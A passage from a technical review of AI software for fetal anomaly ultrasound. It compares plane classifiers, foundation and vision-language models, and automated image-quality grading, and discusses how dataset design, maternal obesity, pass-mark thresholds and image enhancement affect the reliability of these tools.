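| Four-chamber | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 95.0% | 64% |
| Kidneys | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 78.4% | 74% |
| Spine, sagittal | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 96.2% | 92% |
| Three-vessel | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 81.9% | 60% |
| Profile | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 97.7% | 78% |
| Right outflow | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 73.1% | 54% |

The network's average F1 was 0.798, its retrieval accuracy was 90.09%, and 77.8% of its boxes were correct. The F1 average includes background as a fourteenth class, which scored 0.99; the planes alone average 0.79. This version of the network processed 125 frames a second on a single graphics card of the time, or 28 when it also drew boxes. A version with twice as many filters per layer reached an F1 of 0.828 but processed only 17 frames a second when drawing boxes, too slow for video recorded at 25.

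The profile's low precision understates the true figure. Sonographers label only the frames they save, so every video contains many good views that nobody labelled, and some of these ended up among the random "background" frames. When the researchers checked the apparent false positives for the profile and the sagittal spine, a very large fraction were correct. They conclude that the published precision is a lower limit.

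That is probably too generous. To keep real planes out of the background set, they used only background frames in which the picture was moving, since sonographers hold the probe fairly still once they have found a plane. This also excluded frames where the sonographer paused and decided that the view was not good enough, which must be among the hardest to reject. The frames that did show planes came from moments when a sonographer had pressed the freeze button, so they were better than the frames on either side. The retrieval test avoids both problems by using whole videos, so its 90% is the most informative of the three results. At that rate, a search for all 13 planes would return a little over one wrong view per scan.

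### Why the heart views are hardest

Average retrieval accuracy was 82.1% for the four heart views and 93.6% for the other nine. The network most often confused the right outflow view with the three-vessel view, and two sonographers may also disagree about which of these an image shows.

A shortage of examples does not explain the gap. The test set contained about 300 frames of each heart view but only 92 profiles and 81 coronal spines, and the network retrieved both more than 95% of the time. The heart is small, and its defining structures are thin-walled vessels a few millimetres across. It also changes shape more than twice a second, so two frames of the same slice can look different. SonoNet processes each frame separately, so it can't use the movement that helps a sonographer tell a vessel from a chamber. Baumgartner and colleagues expected the heart views to gain the most from adding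 information about time.

The four-chamber view was much easier to retrieve from a scan (95%) than to recognise in any given frame (recall of 0.73), presumably because a scan usually contains at least one clear example. Retrieval had no such advantage for the outflow views, which sonographers need to detect transposition.

### Finding a structure without box labels

SonoNet's training images had no boxes drawn around structures, which would take experts a long time to add to thousands of images. Each image was labelled only with its view, such as the femur view. The network can still locate the femur, because its coarse map for that class has high values in the cells where it found evidence of the view.

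A map of 14 by 18 cells is too blurred for a box, so the software works backwards from it. For each pixel, it calculates how much a small change in brightness would alter the values in the map, and gives more weight to the cells that were already high:

*S* = Σₙ *h*ₙ × ∂*h*ₙ/∂*X*

*X* is the frame, *h*ₙ is the value in cell *n*, and the sum leaves out cells with negative values. *S* has one number per pixel. The software blurs *S*, discards the low values and fits a box around the largest remaining patch. The researchers counted a box as correct if its overlap with an expert's box was at least half of the area the two covered together.

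In most of the failures, the box was the wrong size rather than in the wrong place. In the abdominal view, the method sometimes marked only the stomach, which suggests that the classifier may rely mostly on the stomach to recognise this plane. If so, it may accept slices that fail ISUOG's other requirements.

### The Barcelona stills

Burgos-Artizzu, Coronado-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of deep convolutional neural networks for automatic classification*, set the easier task of classifying saved still images. They collected 12,400 images from 1,792 women at two Barcelona hospitals, taken between 18 and 40 weeks, and released them publicly. A senior clinician sorted the images into the common set of six coarse classes. The researchers trained 19 networks on images from the half of the women whose first visits were earliest, and tested them on images from the other half.

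The best network mislabelled 6.2% of the 5,271 test images. Two research technicians, who sort such images daily but are not clinicians, disagreed with the senior clinician on 5.1% and 6.5%. The network took 0.14 seconds per image and the technicians 3.5 seconds. The network was about as accurate as the people who currently do this task, though one clinician's opinion defined the right answer.

The network was almost perfect on the brain and the cervix and slightly worse than both technicians on the other four classes. It had particular trouble with femurs. The "other" class included the humerus, the tibia and other long bones, which can look very similar in a single slice. A sonographer knows which limb the probe is on because they have just followed it from the hip, but a still image doesn't show this.

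When the researchers split the brain images into the transventricular, transthalamic and transcerebellar planes, the network's error rose to 25.0%, compared with 15.9% and 17.0% for the technicians. These neighbouring slices are hard to tell apart, which the earlier results did not show because the images had been grouped into a single "brain" class.

Pretraining the networks on more than a million ordinary photographs, before training them on ultrasound images, greatly reduced errors. One network had an error rate of 6.5% with pretraining and 14.1% without it. The choice of network mattered less, as most of the 19 designs had error rates between 6% and 8%. Errors rose sharply when networks trained on images from one manufacturer's machine were tested on images from another's.

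### Why stills flatter a classifier

The Barcelona clinician kept only images that met minimum quality requirements, excluding any that were cropped, badly taken or marked with calipers. The researchers filled the "other" class with different views and deliberately left out the rejected images of the five main planes. The set therefore has hardly any near misses, such as abdomens imaged slightly too low or femurs with one end out of view, although a sonographer passes through them on the way to almost every plane in a live scan.

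The proportion of frames that show a standard plane matters as much as the quality of the frames, just as the rarity of a condition lowers a test's predictive value. A hypothetical scan of 11.4 minutes at 30 frames a second contains about 20,500 frames. In this example, one frame in 25 shows a standard plane, as in the SonoNet test, and the classifier recognises 90% of these but wrongly labels 1% of background frames as a plane.

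| | Barcelona mix | Full scan |
|---|---|---|
| Frames showing a plane | 8,187 | 820 |
| Other or background frames | 4,213 | 19,700 |
| Planes recognised (90%) | 7,368 | 738 |
| False labels (1%) | 42 | 197 |
| Share of labelled frames that are false | 0.6% | 21% |

False labels make up a larger share of the frames labelled as rarer planes. If the 197 false labels were spread evenly over 13 planes, each plane would receive about 15. A lips view held for one second would contribute 27 correctly recognised frames, so more than a third of the frames labelled "lips" would be wrong. If the sonographer never obtained the lips view, all 15 would be wrong. A maternity service would want a checklist to catch that omission, but a checklist that needs only one frame would mark the view as obtained.

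### Using time to remove errors

The simplest remedy is smoothing, in which the software labels each frame by a majority vote over, say, five neighbouring frames. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of being mislabelled, the chance that at least three out of five were wrong would be about 1 in 100,000, and the 200 false labels would almost disappear.

In reality, errors cluster because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A model that mistakes a humerus for a femur will keep doing so for as long as the probe rests on it. Suppose that half of the 200 false labels occur in isolated frames and the other half in ten runs of ten frames. The five-frame vote removes all the isolated errors and none of the runs. Requiring a label to persist for half a second would remove the runs too, but it would also discard real views that the sonographer saw for less than half a second before the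 fetus moved. Those are likely to be the difficult views, so longer smoothing reduces false labels but misses more planes.

The other remedy is to save only the highest-scoring frames for each plane. If the software saves three for each of 13 planes, taken from different moments in the scan, the sonographer has 39 frames to check instead of more than 900. A false label then matters only if it outscores the real views. The SonoNet retrieval test kept only the top frame for each plane, which is why its accuracy was so much better than would be expected from the frame-by-frame F1. However, some frame will score highest even for a plane that never appeared, so the software needs a minimum score below which it reports the plane as missing. Developers have to set that threshold on scans in which some planes are missing.

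Using many frames can also improve measurements. In *Whole examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans*, Venturini, Budd and colleagues (2025) combined automatic measurements from the whole examination instead of relying on a few selected images, and reported human-level accuracy. Averaging many measurements reduces random errors in placing the calipers, but it does not remove an error that every frame shares, such as a slice that is always slightly too low.

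*FetalAgents* (2026) goes further towards an automatic summary. It coordinates several specialised models to extract key frames of different planes from a continuous video, and compares the findings with the date of the woman's last period. The data for its key-frame model came from sweeps over a phantom, an artificial fetus for training sonographers. A real fetus, unlike a phantom, can roll over or hide its face, so this part of the system still needs to be proven on ordinary scans.

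### What the order of a scan can and cannot tell the software

If every sonographer followed the same order, software could use the last plane to predict the next and reject labels that came out of sequence. In *Clinical workflow of sonographers performing fetal anomaly ultrasound scans*, Drukker, Sharma and colleagues (2022) tested whether such an order exists. They recorded 496 complete anomaly scans by 14 operators at an Oxford hospital. Software detected each time the operator froze or saved the picture, about 39 times per scan, and extracted a five-second clip around it. The researchers labelled the clips from 62 scans by hand and used them to train a network that labelled the rest.

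No two scans followed the same sequence. Operators began with the head in 24.4% of scans, the spine in 23.2% and the heart in 22.8%. The starting point probably depended on how the fetus was lying. Operators also returned to structures they had already captured, saving or freezing images of the heart nearly seven times per scan on average. Some pairs of structures were common, such as the head followed directly by the lips, which occurred in 42.7% of scans. But the most frequent run of four structures occurred in only 4.2%.

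Software should therefore treat the list of planes as a checklist in no fixed order. Planes that often follow one another could still help with a doubtful frame, since a possible lips view is more likely to be correct just after a head view. But a classifier that relies on these pairs may do worse with a sonographer who scans in a different order.

The study also shows how much easier recognition becomes when a person has already chosen the moment. The scans lasted 32 minutes on average, which would be nearly 58,000 frames at 30 frames a second, and the operators' use of the freeze button reduced these to 39 clips. The network still found all five of the structures that the English programme requires sonographers to save in only 72.4% of scans, and the kidneys in 50.2%. Drukker and colleagues could not tell how many of the missing structures the operators had omitted and how many the network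 had mislabelled or put in its "mixed" category, which held about ten clips per scan. A maternity service that used such labels to audit its staff might therefore blame a sonographer for the software's mistake.

### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Researchers hope that foundation models will need fewer labelled images for plane recognition and perform better on unfamiliar ones. They use these models in three main ways. Linear probing freezes the model and trains only a small final layer on its output, fine-tuning retrains the whole model, and zero-shot classification uses the model with no further training.

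*FetalCLIP* (Maani, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known example of the zero-shot approach. The researchers trained the model on 207,943 images from routine scans and 2,092 from a textbook, each with a caption. One network converts the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the caption. Training makes the two lists more similar if the image and caption belong together, and less similar if they do not. To classify a new image, the researchers describe each plane in words and choose the description whose numbers are closest to the image's.

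On the Barcelona stills, with the brain split into its three planes, FetalCLIP achieved an average F1 of 87.1%, 17.2 points above SonoNet. The comparison is unfair to SonoNet, whose 13 planes do not include the cervix or a separate transthalamic view. FetalCLIP was "zero-shot" only in the sense that it used no labels from Barcelona. A language model wrote the captions for the routine images it trained on, using labels that clinicians had assigned.

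Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) built *SonoCLIP*, a larger model of the same type, using 1.44 million images of 24 planes from 36,482 women. They added a second input, a mask that outlines a structure in the image. Without retraining the model, they tested it on about 100 images per plane from another hospital.

| Model | First choice correct | Correct answer in top five |
|---|---|---|
| FetalCLIP | 39.8% | 83.3% |
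| SonoCLIP without masks | 58.4% | 94.5% |
| SonoCLIP with masks | 85.0% | 99.0% |

The result without masks is a better guide to live use. A mask around the bladder or the cerebellum largely identifies the plane, and during a scan the software would have to draw the right outline before it had identified the plane. FetalCLIP did far worse on this test than on the Barcelona one, which has a shorter list of planes, but the images also came from a different hospital.

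### Comparing foundation models with ordinary networks

*Benchmarking Ultrasound Foundation Models for Fetal Plane Classification* (Barrientos, Du and Dvornek, 2026) compared four ultrasound foundation models with three models pretrained on photographs. The study trained all seven on the Barcelona training images and evaluated them on the same six-class test.

| Model | Pretraining images | F1, frozen | F1, fully retrained |
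|---|---|---|---|
| USFM | 2.2 million ultrasound | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| ResNet50 | Photographs | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Photographs | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| MOFO | 7,039 ultrasound | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| FetalCLIP | 207,943 fetal ultrasound | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| UltraSAM | 280,000 ultrasound | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| DINOv3 | Photographs | 0.76 | 0.61 |

With full retraining, the best foundation model beat ResNet50, an ordinary convolutional network already in the 2020 study, by 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, or about 30 of the 5,271 test images. In six years, the best accuracy on these stills has risen from 93.8% to 95.2%. Two technicians differed from the reference by 5.1% and 6.5%, so there may be little real improvement left to measure, and this test can no longer distinguish between good classifiers.

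Foundation models have a clearer advantage when a hospital has few labelled images or little computing power. With their weights frozen, FetalCLIP scored 0.93 and ResNet50 scored 0.73. Maani and colleagues found that FetalCLIP trained on labelled images from 32 women did about as well as a general medical model trained on images from 717 women. Barrientos and colleagues recommend FetalCLIP for small projects and USFM for those with the resources to retrain the whole model.

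The low scores in the right-hand column should be read with caution. FetalCLIP lost 20 points when the researchers retrained all of it, which they attribute to overwriting what it had already learned. But they used the same starting step size for every model, and a smaller one might have prevented much of the drop. Frozen scores are also sensitive to the training recipe. In *General Methods Make Great Domain-specific Foundation Models* by Ambsdorf, Munk and colleagues (2025), frozen USFM scored an F1 of 0.43 on the Barcelona stills, less than half its score in the later benchmark.

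Ambsdorf and colleagues trained their model, UltraDINO, on two million unlabelled images from Danish screening. With its weights frozen, it reached an F1 of 0.95 on the Barcelona stills, the best result for a frozen model among these studies. After full retraining, it beat the models pretrained on photographs by only about half a point. Networks with no pretraining scored 0.85. Some pretraining is evidently essential, but when several thousand labelled images are available for later training, using ultrasound images rather than photographs for pretraining makes little difference to performance on the coarse classes.

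Pretraining on ultrasound instead of photographs makes a large difference for planes that look alike. *Challenging DINOv3 Foundation Model under Low Inter-Class Variability* (Conti, Rosati and colleagues, 2025) used the three Barcelona brain planes to compare DINOv3 pretrained on photographs with the same design pretrained on 188,000 public fetal ultrasound images. For the largest frozen version, the average F1 was 0.55 with photographs and 0.74 with ultrasound. The transventricular plane accounted for most of the gap, with an F1 of 0.13 with photographs and 0.66 with ultrasound. The model pretrained on photographs assigned most images of this plane to one of the other two planes.

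Retraining the whole network did not close the gap. A medium-sized version scored 0.52 when pretrained on photographs and 0.73 when pretrained on ultrasound. The better results are still only about level with the 75% accuracy that an ordinary network achieved on these planes in 2020, and below the technicians' 83% and 84%. About 95% of the ultrasound images used for pretraining were frames from abdominal sweeps, which may be why they did not help more with the brain. Pretraining on a larger collection of head images might work better. On current evidence, foundation models have reduced the number of labels needed for the easy distinctions but have not solved the difficult ones.

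### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A sonographer could ask it which planes are still missing or why it rejected a frame, which is not possible with a plain classifier.

*A visually grounded language model for fetal ultrasound understanding* (Guo, Alsharid and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model called Sonomate. It learned from 525 scan videos and the recorded speech of the seven sonographers who performed them. The speech provides labels with almost no extra work, but the labels are messy. Only about a third of the sentences described the picture, and sonographers often named a structure before reaching it. The researchers extracted the anatomical words from each sentence, matched them to frames over a wider stretch of video and corrected doubtful matches during training.

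Sonomate can name anatomy and answer questions about images and video. It takes about 8 milliseconds per image with a graphics processor, fast enough for live use, but 100 milliseconds without one, which allows only ten frames a second. Answering questions about a four-minute video takes around nine seconds with a graphics processor if the software has not already analysed the frames.

General-purpose models have had much less exposure to fetal ultrasound. *Fetal-Gauge* (Alasmawi, Saeed and Yaqub, 2025) tested 15 models on 93,451 multiple-choice questions about 42,036 images from 13 public collections. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5, correctly answered 55% of all the questions and 66% of those about planes. Random guessing would score 26% on both. Most of the others, including several built for medicine, scored close to chance. Many models seemed to rely on the overall outline. When shown one clear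 image of the kidneys in cross-section, none recognised it, and most chose the transcerebellar or the four-chamber view, which are also oval.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer general models are considerably stronger. There appear to be no published scores for 2026 models on Fetal-Gauge, so the 55% reflects general models as of late 2025 and may well understate what they can do now. By then, training on the benchmark's own training images had already raised a freely available Llama model with 11 billion parameters from 40% to 89% on plane questions. Those images came from 11 of the 13 collections in the test, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would perform at a new hospital.

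Even a perfect score would not show that a model could follow a live scan. Nearly half of the images show phantoms, and Alasmawi and colleagues removed the "other" class, so the model never has to reject a background frame. Each question also comes with a short list of answers, one of them correct. The questions most relevant to the sonographer's next decision ask whether an image meets the standard for its plane. GPT-5 answered 62% of these correctly and the best specially trained model 74%, compared with 47% for guessing.

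## Checking that an image is good enough to judge

A correct label only identifies the view. A four-chamber view can be recognisable but too dim, too small or too slanted to rule out a hole between the ventricles, so a person or another model still has to decide whether the image is good enough to show a defect.

Many images saved in routine practice are not good enough to judge. In *I saw, I conceived, I concluded*, Lin, Feragen and colleagues (2022) had an expert sort 2,666 images from Danish third-trimester scans. Only 65 of the 621 head images and 133 of the 678 abdominal images met the international criteria for a standard plane, compared with 539 of the 598 femur images.

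### What makes an image poor

Soft tissue weakens ultrasound by roughly half a decibel per centimetre for each megahertz of frequency, and the echo has to travel back through the same tissue. For an extra *d* centimetres of abdominal wall and a frequency of *f* megahertz:

extra loss in decibels ≈ 0.5 × *f* × 2*d*

Four extra centimetres of tissue weaken a 5 megahertz echo by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its power. Switching to 3 megahertz reduces the loss to 12 decibels, which leaves about a sixteenth of the power, but it also lengthens the wavelength from 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres, which blurs fine detail. Turning up the gain brightens the picture but amplifies the noise along with the echo.

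| Cause | Usual appearance on screen | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Thick abdominal wall | Grainy picture that fades with depth | Lower frequency, or a thinner part of the wall |
| Bone | Black band behind a bright rib, skull or limb | Another angle |
| Fetal position | Clear picture of the wrong slice, or a spine that shadows the heart | Wait for the fetus to move |
| Little amniotic fluid | Crowded picture in which skin, lips and limbs merge with the tissue around them | Often none |
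| Abdominal scar | Dark or blurred band running down from the skin | Slide the probe to one side |
| Fibroid (benign growth in the uterus) | Patchy shadow, sometimes with the fetus pushed aside | Scan from the other side |
| Gain too low | Faint walls disappear and can look like holes | Turn it up |
| Gain too high | Grey haze fills the fluid spaces | Turn it down |
| Depth too great | Fetus fills only a small part of the screen | Reduce the depth or zoom in |
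| Focus at the wrong depth | Small structures smear sideways | Move the focus |

A small picture is a particular problem for software that shrinks each frame before analysing it. SonoNet, for example, works on frames 224 pixels high. At a depth setting of 16 centimetres, each pixel covers about 0.7 millimetres, so a 2-millimetre hole in the heart is less than three pixels wide.

A poor image can also be a sign of an anomaly. By mid-pregnancy most of the amniotic fluid is fetal urine, so a fetus with no kidneys has almost no fluid around it, which makes its anatomy hard to see. Software that treats the poor image purely as a technical failure would miss this clue to the diagnosis.

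Some difficult scans are predictable. *A Multicentric Analysis of a Pre-Ecographic Score in Pregnancy* covers 445 women in southern Italy. The score predicted how satisfied operators were with the examination, based on features such as the woman's weight, fibroids, earlier abdominal operations and how strongly her tissue absorbed sound. The link held regardless of who did the scan and how long it took.

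### Maternal weight and incomplete scans

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and a BMI of 30 or more counts as obesity. In *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations*, Combs, Ashimi Balogun and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15,723 detailed scans at seven American specialist practices. They counted a scan as incomplete if the report listed any of 36 views as inadequate or left any of them blank.

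| Group | Incomplete scans |
|---|---|
| BMI under 30 | 31.2% |
| BMI 30 or more | 62.3% |
| Scan in week 18 | 57.0% |
| Scan in weeks 19 to 23 | 39.6% |
| Previous caesarean | 47.1% |
| No previous caesarean | 39.6% |

After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an incomplete scan were about 3.6 times as high in women with obesity. Across all women, the right outflow view was inadequate in 16.1% of scans, the four-chamber view in 14.1% and the view of the lowest part of the spine in 12.0%. Views of the stomach and lateral ventricles were inadequate in fewer than 0.5%. The English scan requires far fewer views, so its overall rate of incomplete scans should be lower, but the same views are likely to be hard to capture well.

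Completion falls further with severe obesity. *Limitations of Aneuploidy and Anomaly Detection in the Obese Patient*, a review, cites a study of about 10,000 women in which sonographers completed 68% of scans in women of normal weight and 30% in those with a BMI above 40. In *Technical and Maternal Factors Associated with Fetal Anatomic Survey Completion*, Tvina, Cruz and colleagues (2025) studied 574 women with a BMI of at least 40. Fewer than half had a complete scan at the first attempt, and the heart was the most common problem. The heaviest women were less likely to have a complete scan, but their scans were no longer than the others'. Longer appointments might help. Combs and colleagues cite a study in which incomplete scans fell from 46% to 20% when appointments were extended from 30 to 45 minutes.

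An examination sometimes remains incomplete even after repeat visits. In research that Combs and colleagues cite, 11% of women with a BMI above 30, and 25% of those above 50, gave birth without having had a complete examination.

According to *Pregnancy Care for Patients With Super Morbid Obesity*, the sensitivity of ultrasound for structural anomalies also falls significantly as obesity becomes more severe. The same review lists heart defects and neural tube defects, including spina bifida, among the anomalies that are more common when the mother has obesity. The heart and spine are therefore both harder to see in these pregnancies and more likely to be abnormal.

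### Scoring an image against a checklist

The simplest way to grade an image is to count how many of the plane's requirements it meets. Yaqub, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Quality‐improvement program for ultrasound‐based fetal anatomy screening using large‐scale clinical audit*, used this method in an audit of two years of anomaly scans at a British hospital. Twelve experienced sonographers from other hospitals assessed the images:

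score = criteria met / criteria for that view

The abdominal view has six criteria. The table applies them to two imaginary images, and its last column gives the percentage of real images on which two reviewers agreed about each criterion.

| Criterion | Image A | Image B | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach visible | Yes | Yes | 94.4% |
| Umbilical vein at the right place and level | No | Yes | 77.5% |
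| Circular outline | Yes | Yes | 83.4% |
| No kidneys visible | Yes | Yes | 90.1% |
| Abdomen large enough on screen | Yes | No | 86.5% |
| Calipers correctly placed | Yes | Yes | 69.4% |
| Score | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 | |

A plain count of the criteria an image meets can give the same score to two images with very different faults. If one shows the wrong slice, its circumference may be wrong however carefully the sonographer measures it, while one that shows the right slice a little too small may still be usable. *Towards automated extraction of 2D standard fetal head planes* describes a better rule for the brain planes. Its reviewers could pass an image despite a minor fault such as slight asymmetry, but the key landmarks, such as the cavum, had to be visible.

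The reviewers agreed on 82.7% of all the criteria in the audit. If disagreements on the six abdominal criteria were independent, two reviewers would give identical answers to all six for only about a third of images (0.944 × 0.775 × 0.834 × 0.901 × 0.865 × 0.694 = 0.33). Any software trained on one reviewer's answers will reproduce some of that person's habits.

The audit also shows why hospitals might want to automate the work. Assessing the first year's images took about 876 hours. After the department gave its sonographers feedback and extra training, the median score rose from 0.83 to 0.86 and the share of scans with all six required images rose from 72% to 78%, with the weakest performers improving most.

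### Automating the grade

One approach is to find the required structures and grade how clearly they appear. Taksoee-Vester, Mikolaj and colleagues (2024), in *AI supported fetal echocardiography with quality assessment*, built a model that outlines 28 structures in eight heart views and gives each image a quality score from 1 to 10. A perfectly outlined structure scores 10, a blurred or partly shadowed one scores 5, and an invisible one scores 1. They used 5,363 images from 2,551 Danish pregnancies. About half were non-heart images, used to train the model when to outline nothing.

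The model identified the required structures with an average accuracy of 0.91, or 0.97 on images with above-average quality scores. For the three-vessel-and-trachea view, accuracy was 0.74 overall and 0.92 on the better images. The researchers kept adding training images until accuracy on the better images reached 90%, so the higher figures partly reflect that target.

They then recorded 100 new scans and compared the images the model chose with those the clinicians had saved. Blinded experts and sonographers rated the two as equal in 44.8% of votes, preferred the clinician's image in 36.5% and preferred the model's in 18.7%. The raters often disagreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Experts also agreed with the model's quality scores less often when the scores were low, so the model was least reliable on poor images, which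 it most needed to identify.

A model can also learn the grade from experts' overall judgements. *Learning semantic image quality for fetal ultrasound from noisy ranking annotation* (Lin, Ambsdorf and colleagues, 2024) used expert rankings because people find it easier to pick the better of two images than to give each a number. An expert sorted images in groups of six, then merged the groups by repeatedly choosing the better of the two leading images. The full set contained 864 third-trimester images of heads, abdomens and femurs.

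The researchers measured rank correlation on 60 head images kept for testing. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One expert, several days apart | 0.794 |
| Model and that expert's average ranking | 0.652 |
| That expert and a second expert | 0.549 |
| General image-quality method and the first expert's average ranking | 0.065 |

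The model agreed with the first expert more closely than the second expert did, but the first expert had also ranked the head images used for training. The result may therefore show that the model learned one person's preferences, not that it judges better than a specialist. The general method probably failed because it was designed for ordinary image quality, and a sharp picture of the wrong slice is a worse standard plane than a slightly noisy picture of the right one. Ranking also has a practical drawback, because the best of ten images may still be inadequate.

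Concept-based models are designed to show why an image received its grade. The model by Lin, Feragen and colleagues first outlines the anatomy, then scores properties such as symmetry and the visibility of each landmark, and uses those scores to decide whether the image is a standard plane. If the umbilical vein receives a low score, for instance, the sonographer can see this and adjust the probe.

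The researchers tested whether the visibility scores depended on the right anatomy by painting over individual structures with nearby texture. The score for each covered structure should have fallen to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.02 for the umbilical vein and 0.06 for the cavum, but only to 0.54 for the stomach. A simpler concept model that skipped the outlining stage gave 0.15, 0.24 and 0.68. Both models had evidently learned to predict a stomach from the rest of the image. This is dangerous because a stomach missing from view is one of the abnormalities this plane should reveal.

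In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a modified version on 7,527 images and tested it on 1,163 others and on recordings of 100 third-trimester scans. Two experts accepted its outlines in 83.3% of cases and its explanations in 74.2%. The experts resolved their disagreements by discussion, so these percentages do not measure how often they differed at first.

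The model's overall accuracy on stored images was 96.3%, but its precision for standard head planes was only 0.57, so 43% of the head images it passed were substandard. It wrongly passed only about 12% of the substandard head images, but substandard head images outnumbered standard ones by roughly six to one. The overall accuracy does not reveal this problem because it includes easier classes, such as background frames, which the model classified almost perfectly.

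The recorded scans also give context for the phrase "on par with clinicians". A panel of 36 experts judged whether the images that the software and the clinicians chose met ISUOG's criteria.

| Plane | Software's choice met the standard | Clinician's choice met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Femur | 55% | 63% |
| Abdomen | 40% | 35% |
| Head | 20% | 23% |

Only the difference for the femur was statistically significant. The software matched clinicians on the head largely because neither produced many standard images. Third-trimester heads can be hard to image, so the rates of standard images may be higher at the earlier anomaly scan.

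### Setting the pass mark

Any grade needs a threshold for asking the sonographer to retake the image. The invented example below has 1,000 abdominal images, 800 usable and 200 inadequate.

| Score | Usable | Inadequate | Share inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 480 | 10 | 2% |
| 5 of 6 | 240 | 50 | 17% |
| 4 of 6 | 64 | 80 | 56% |
| 3 or less | 16 | 60 | 79% |

Moving the pass mark exchanges one kind of mistake for the other:

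| Pass mark | Usable images rejected | Inadequate images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 320 (40%) | 10 (5%) |
| 5 | 80 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
| 4 | 16 (2%) | 140 (70%) |

The best pass mark depends on how much worse it is to accept a bad image than to repeat a good one. If it is *R* times worse, the software should reject images with a given score when more than 1/(1 + *R*) of the images with that score are inadequate. With *R* = 10, the limit is 9% and the pass mark should be 6. With *R* = 3, the limit is 25% and a score of 5 is enough. Repeating an image while the woman is still on the couch may take a minute, whereas a new appointment takes much more of her time and causes her much more worry. A service could reasonably use a strict pass mark during the scan and a more lenient one for deciding whether to call her back.

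Small error rates also add up across a scan. The English protocol has 11 views: six archived images and five heart views. If the software wrongly rejected 10% of usable images and the errors were independent, 69% of scans with only usable images would have at least one image rejected. Sonographers who see that many false warnings will probably start to ignore them.

Practices and sonographers already apply very different thresholds for an acceptable image. The share of incomplete scans ranged from 1.3% to 52.7% across the practices that Combs and colleagues reviewed, and from 13.8% to 83.2% among selected sonographers within one practice. The practice with the lowest rate also reported the fewest abnormal views, so the researchers suspected that it was accepting images others would reject. They could not say whose threshold was right because there was no agreed benchmark.

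### When software ticks off an inadequate view

England allows one repeat scan, by 23 weeks and 0 days. If screening still can't be completed, the sonographer records it as incomplete. This leaves little chance to recover from a poor scan, and a woman first scanned at 20 weeks and 6 days has only 15 days to finish screening. *20-week screening scan* lists the woman's BMI, fibroids, abdominal scarring and the position of the fetus as reasons for a repeat, and allows the sonographer to try again the same day before booking another appointment.

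If the image is poor and the sonographer also suspects an abnormality, they should seek a second opinion and refer the woman without delay instead of booking a repeat scan. A quality checker that responds to every failed criterion with "try again" could delay these steps. A missing cavum, for example, may mean that the slice is wrong or that the brain is abnormal, so repeated failure to find it should prompt the sonographer to consider referral.

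Wrongly accepting a view is usually worse than wrongly rejecting one. A wrong rejection wastes time, but a wrong acceptance can lead the sonographer to stop trying for a better image. The woman then goes home without the repeat she should have had, and her record shows a complete examination. Poor images were behind about half of the missed heart defects in the Dutch audit, and software that accepted those images would have made it harder to notice that adequate views were missing.

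Depending partly on how "complete" is defined, an examination can count as complete even if its images are too poor to judge. In *Impact of AI Support on Completion of Fetal Cardiac Screening*, Lam‐Rachlin, Rebarber and colleagues (2026) studied AI software for fetal heart screening in 1,449 examinations and defined completeness as two seconds of video of the four-chamber view and each outflow view. A recognisable view could be dim or slanted for the whole two seconds, so a duration rule needs a separate check of image quality.

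Reporting systems can make the problem worse. The one used in the American practices has an "all normal" option that marks every structure as normal until someone changes the entry. If a plane classifier marks a view as obtained and the report then defaults to normal, nobody may have judged the anatomy.

An independent check can be useful because people tend to rate their own images generously. In *Agreement between antenatal gestational age by ultrasound and clinical records at birth*, three doctors in the Brazilian Amazon rated more than 99% of their own head images as satisfactory, while an outside expert who reviewed 520 of the examinations accepted 94.0% of the head images.

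### Enhancing a poor image

Image enhancement changes the picture after the machine has received the echoes. The mildest form is contrast adjustment, which moves each pixel's brightness *I* further from the image's average, μ, when the factor α is greater than 1:

new brightness = α(*I* − μ) + μ

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Contrast Adjustment Module*, trained a small network to choose ten contrast settings for each image and gave all ten versions to a classifier. On the Barcelona stills, this raised the accuracy of three classifiers by 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points. The best reached 93.5%, about the same as the best ordinary network in 2020, although the studies divided the images differently. The experiment tested only whether software could name the plane, so it doesn't show whether abnormalities remained visible after the contrast was adjusted.

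Contrast adjustment cannot recover missing echoes, and it can erase faint ones. On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, with an average of 100 and α = 2, a faint membrane at 45 and the fluid around it at 40 would receive values of −10 and −20, so both would appear black. Bowel at 180 and bone at 200 would both become white, so the sonographer could no longer compare them to judge whether the bowel is abnormally bright.

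Noise reduction carries a similar risk because many methods average neighbouring pixels. If a dark gap one pixel wide has a brightness of 20 and the heart wall on either side has a brightness of 140, averaging the three raises the gap to 100. A small hole may then look like a slightly faint part of the wall. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Echocardiography*, a review, credits AI with making heart structures more visible through noise reduction and other processing. But smoothing can remove a defect from an image while making the image look better, so a clearer-looking image is not enough to establish that benefit.

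Generative methods learn from many good images what a clear scan usually looks like, then produce a plausible clear version of a poor one. Where the poor image contains little information, the model fills in detail based on its training images, most of which probably show normal anatomy.

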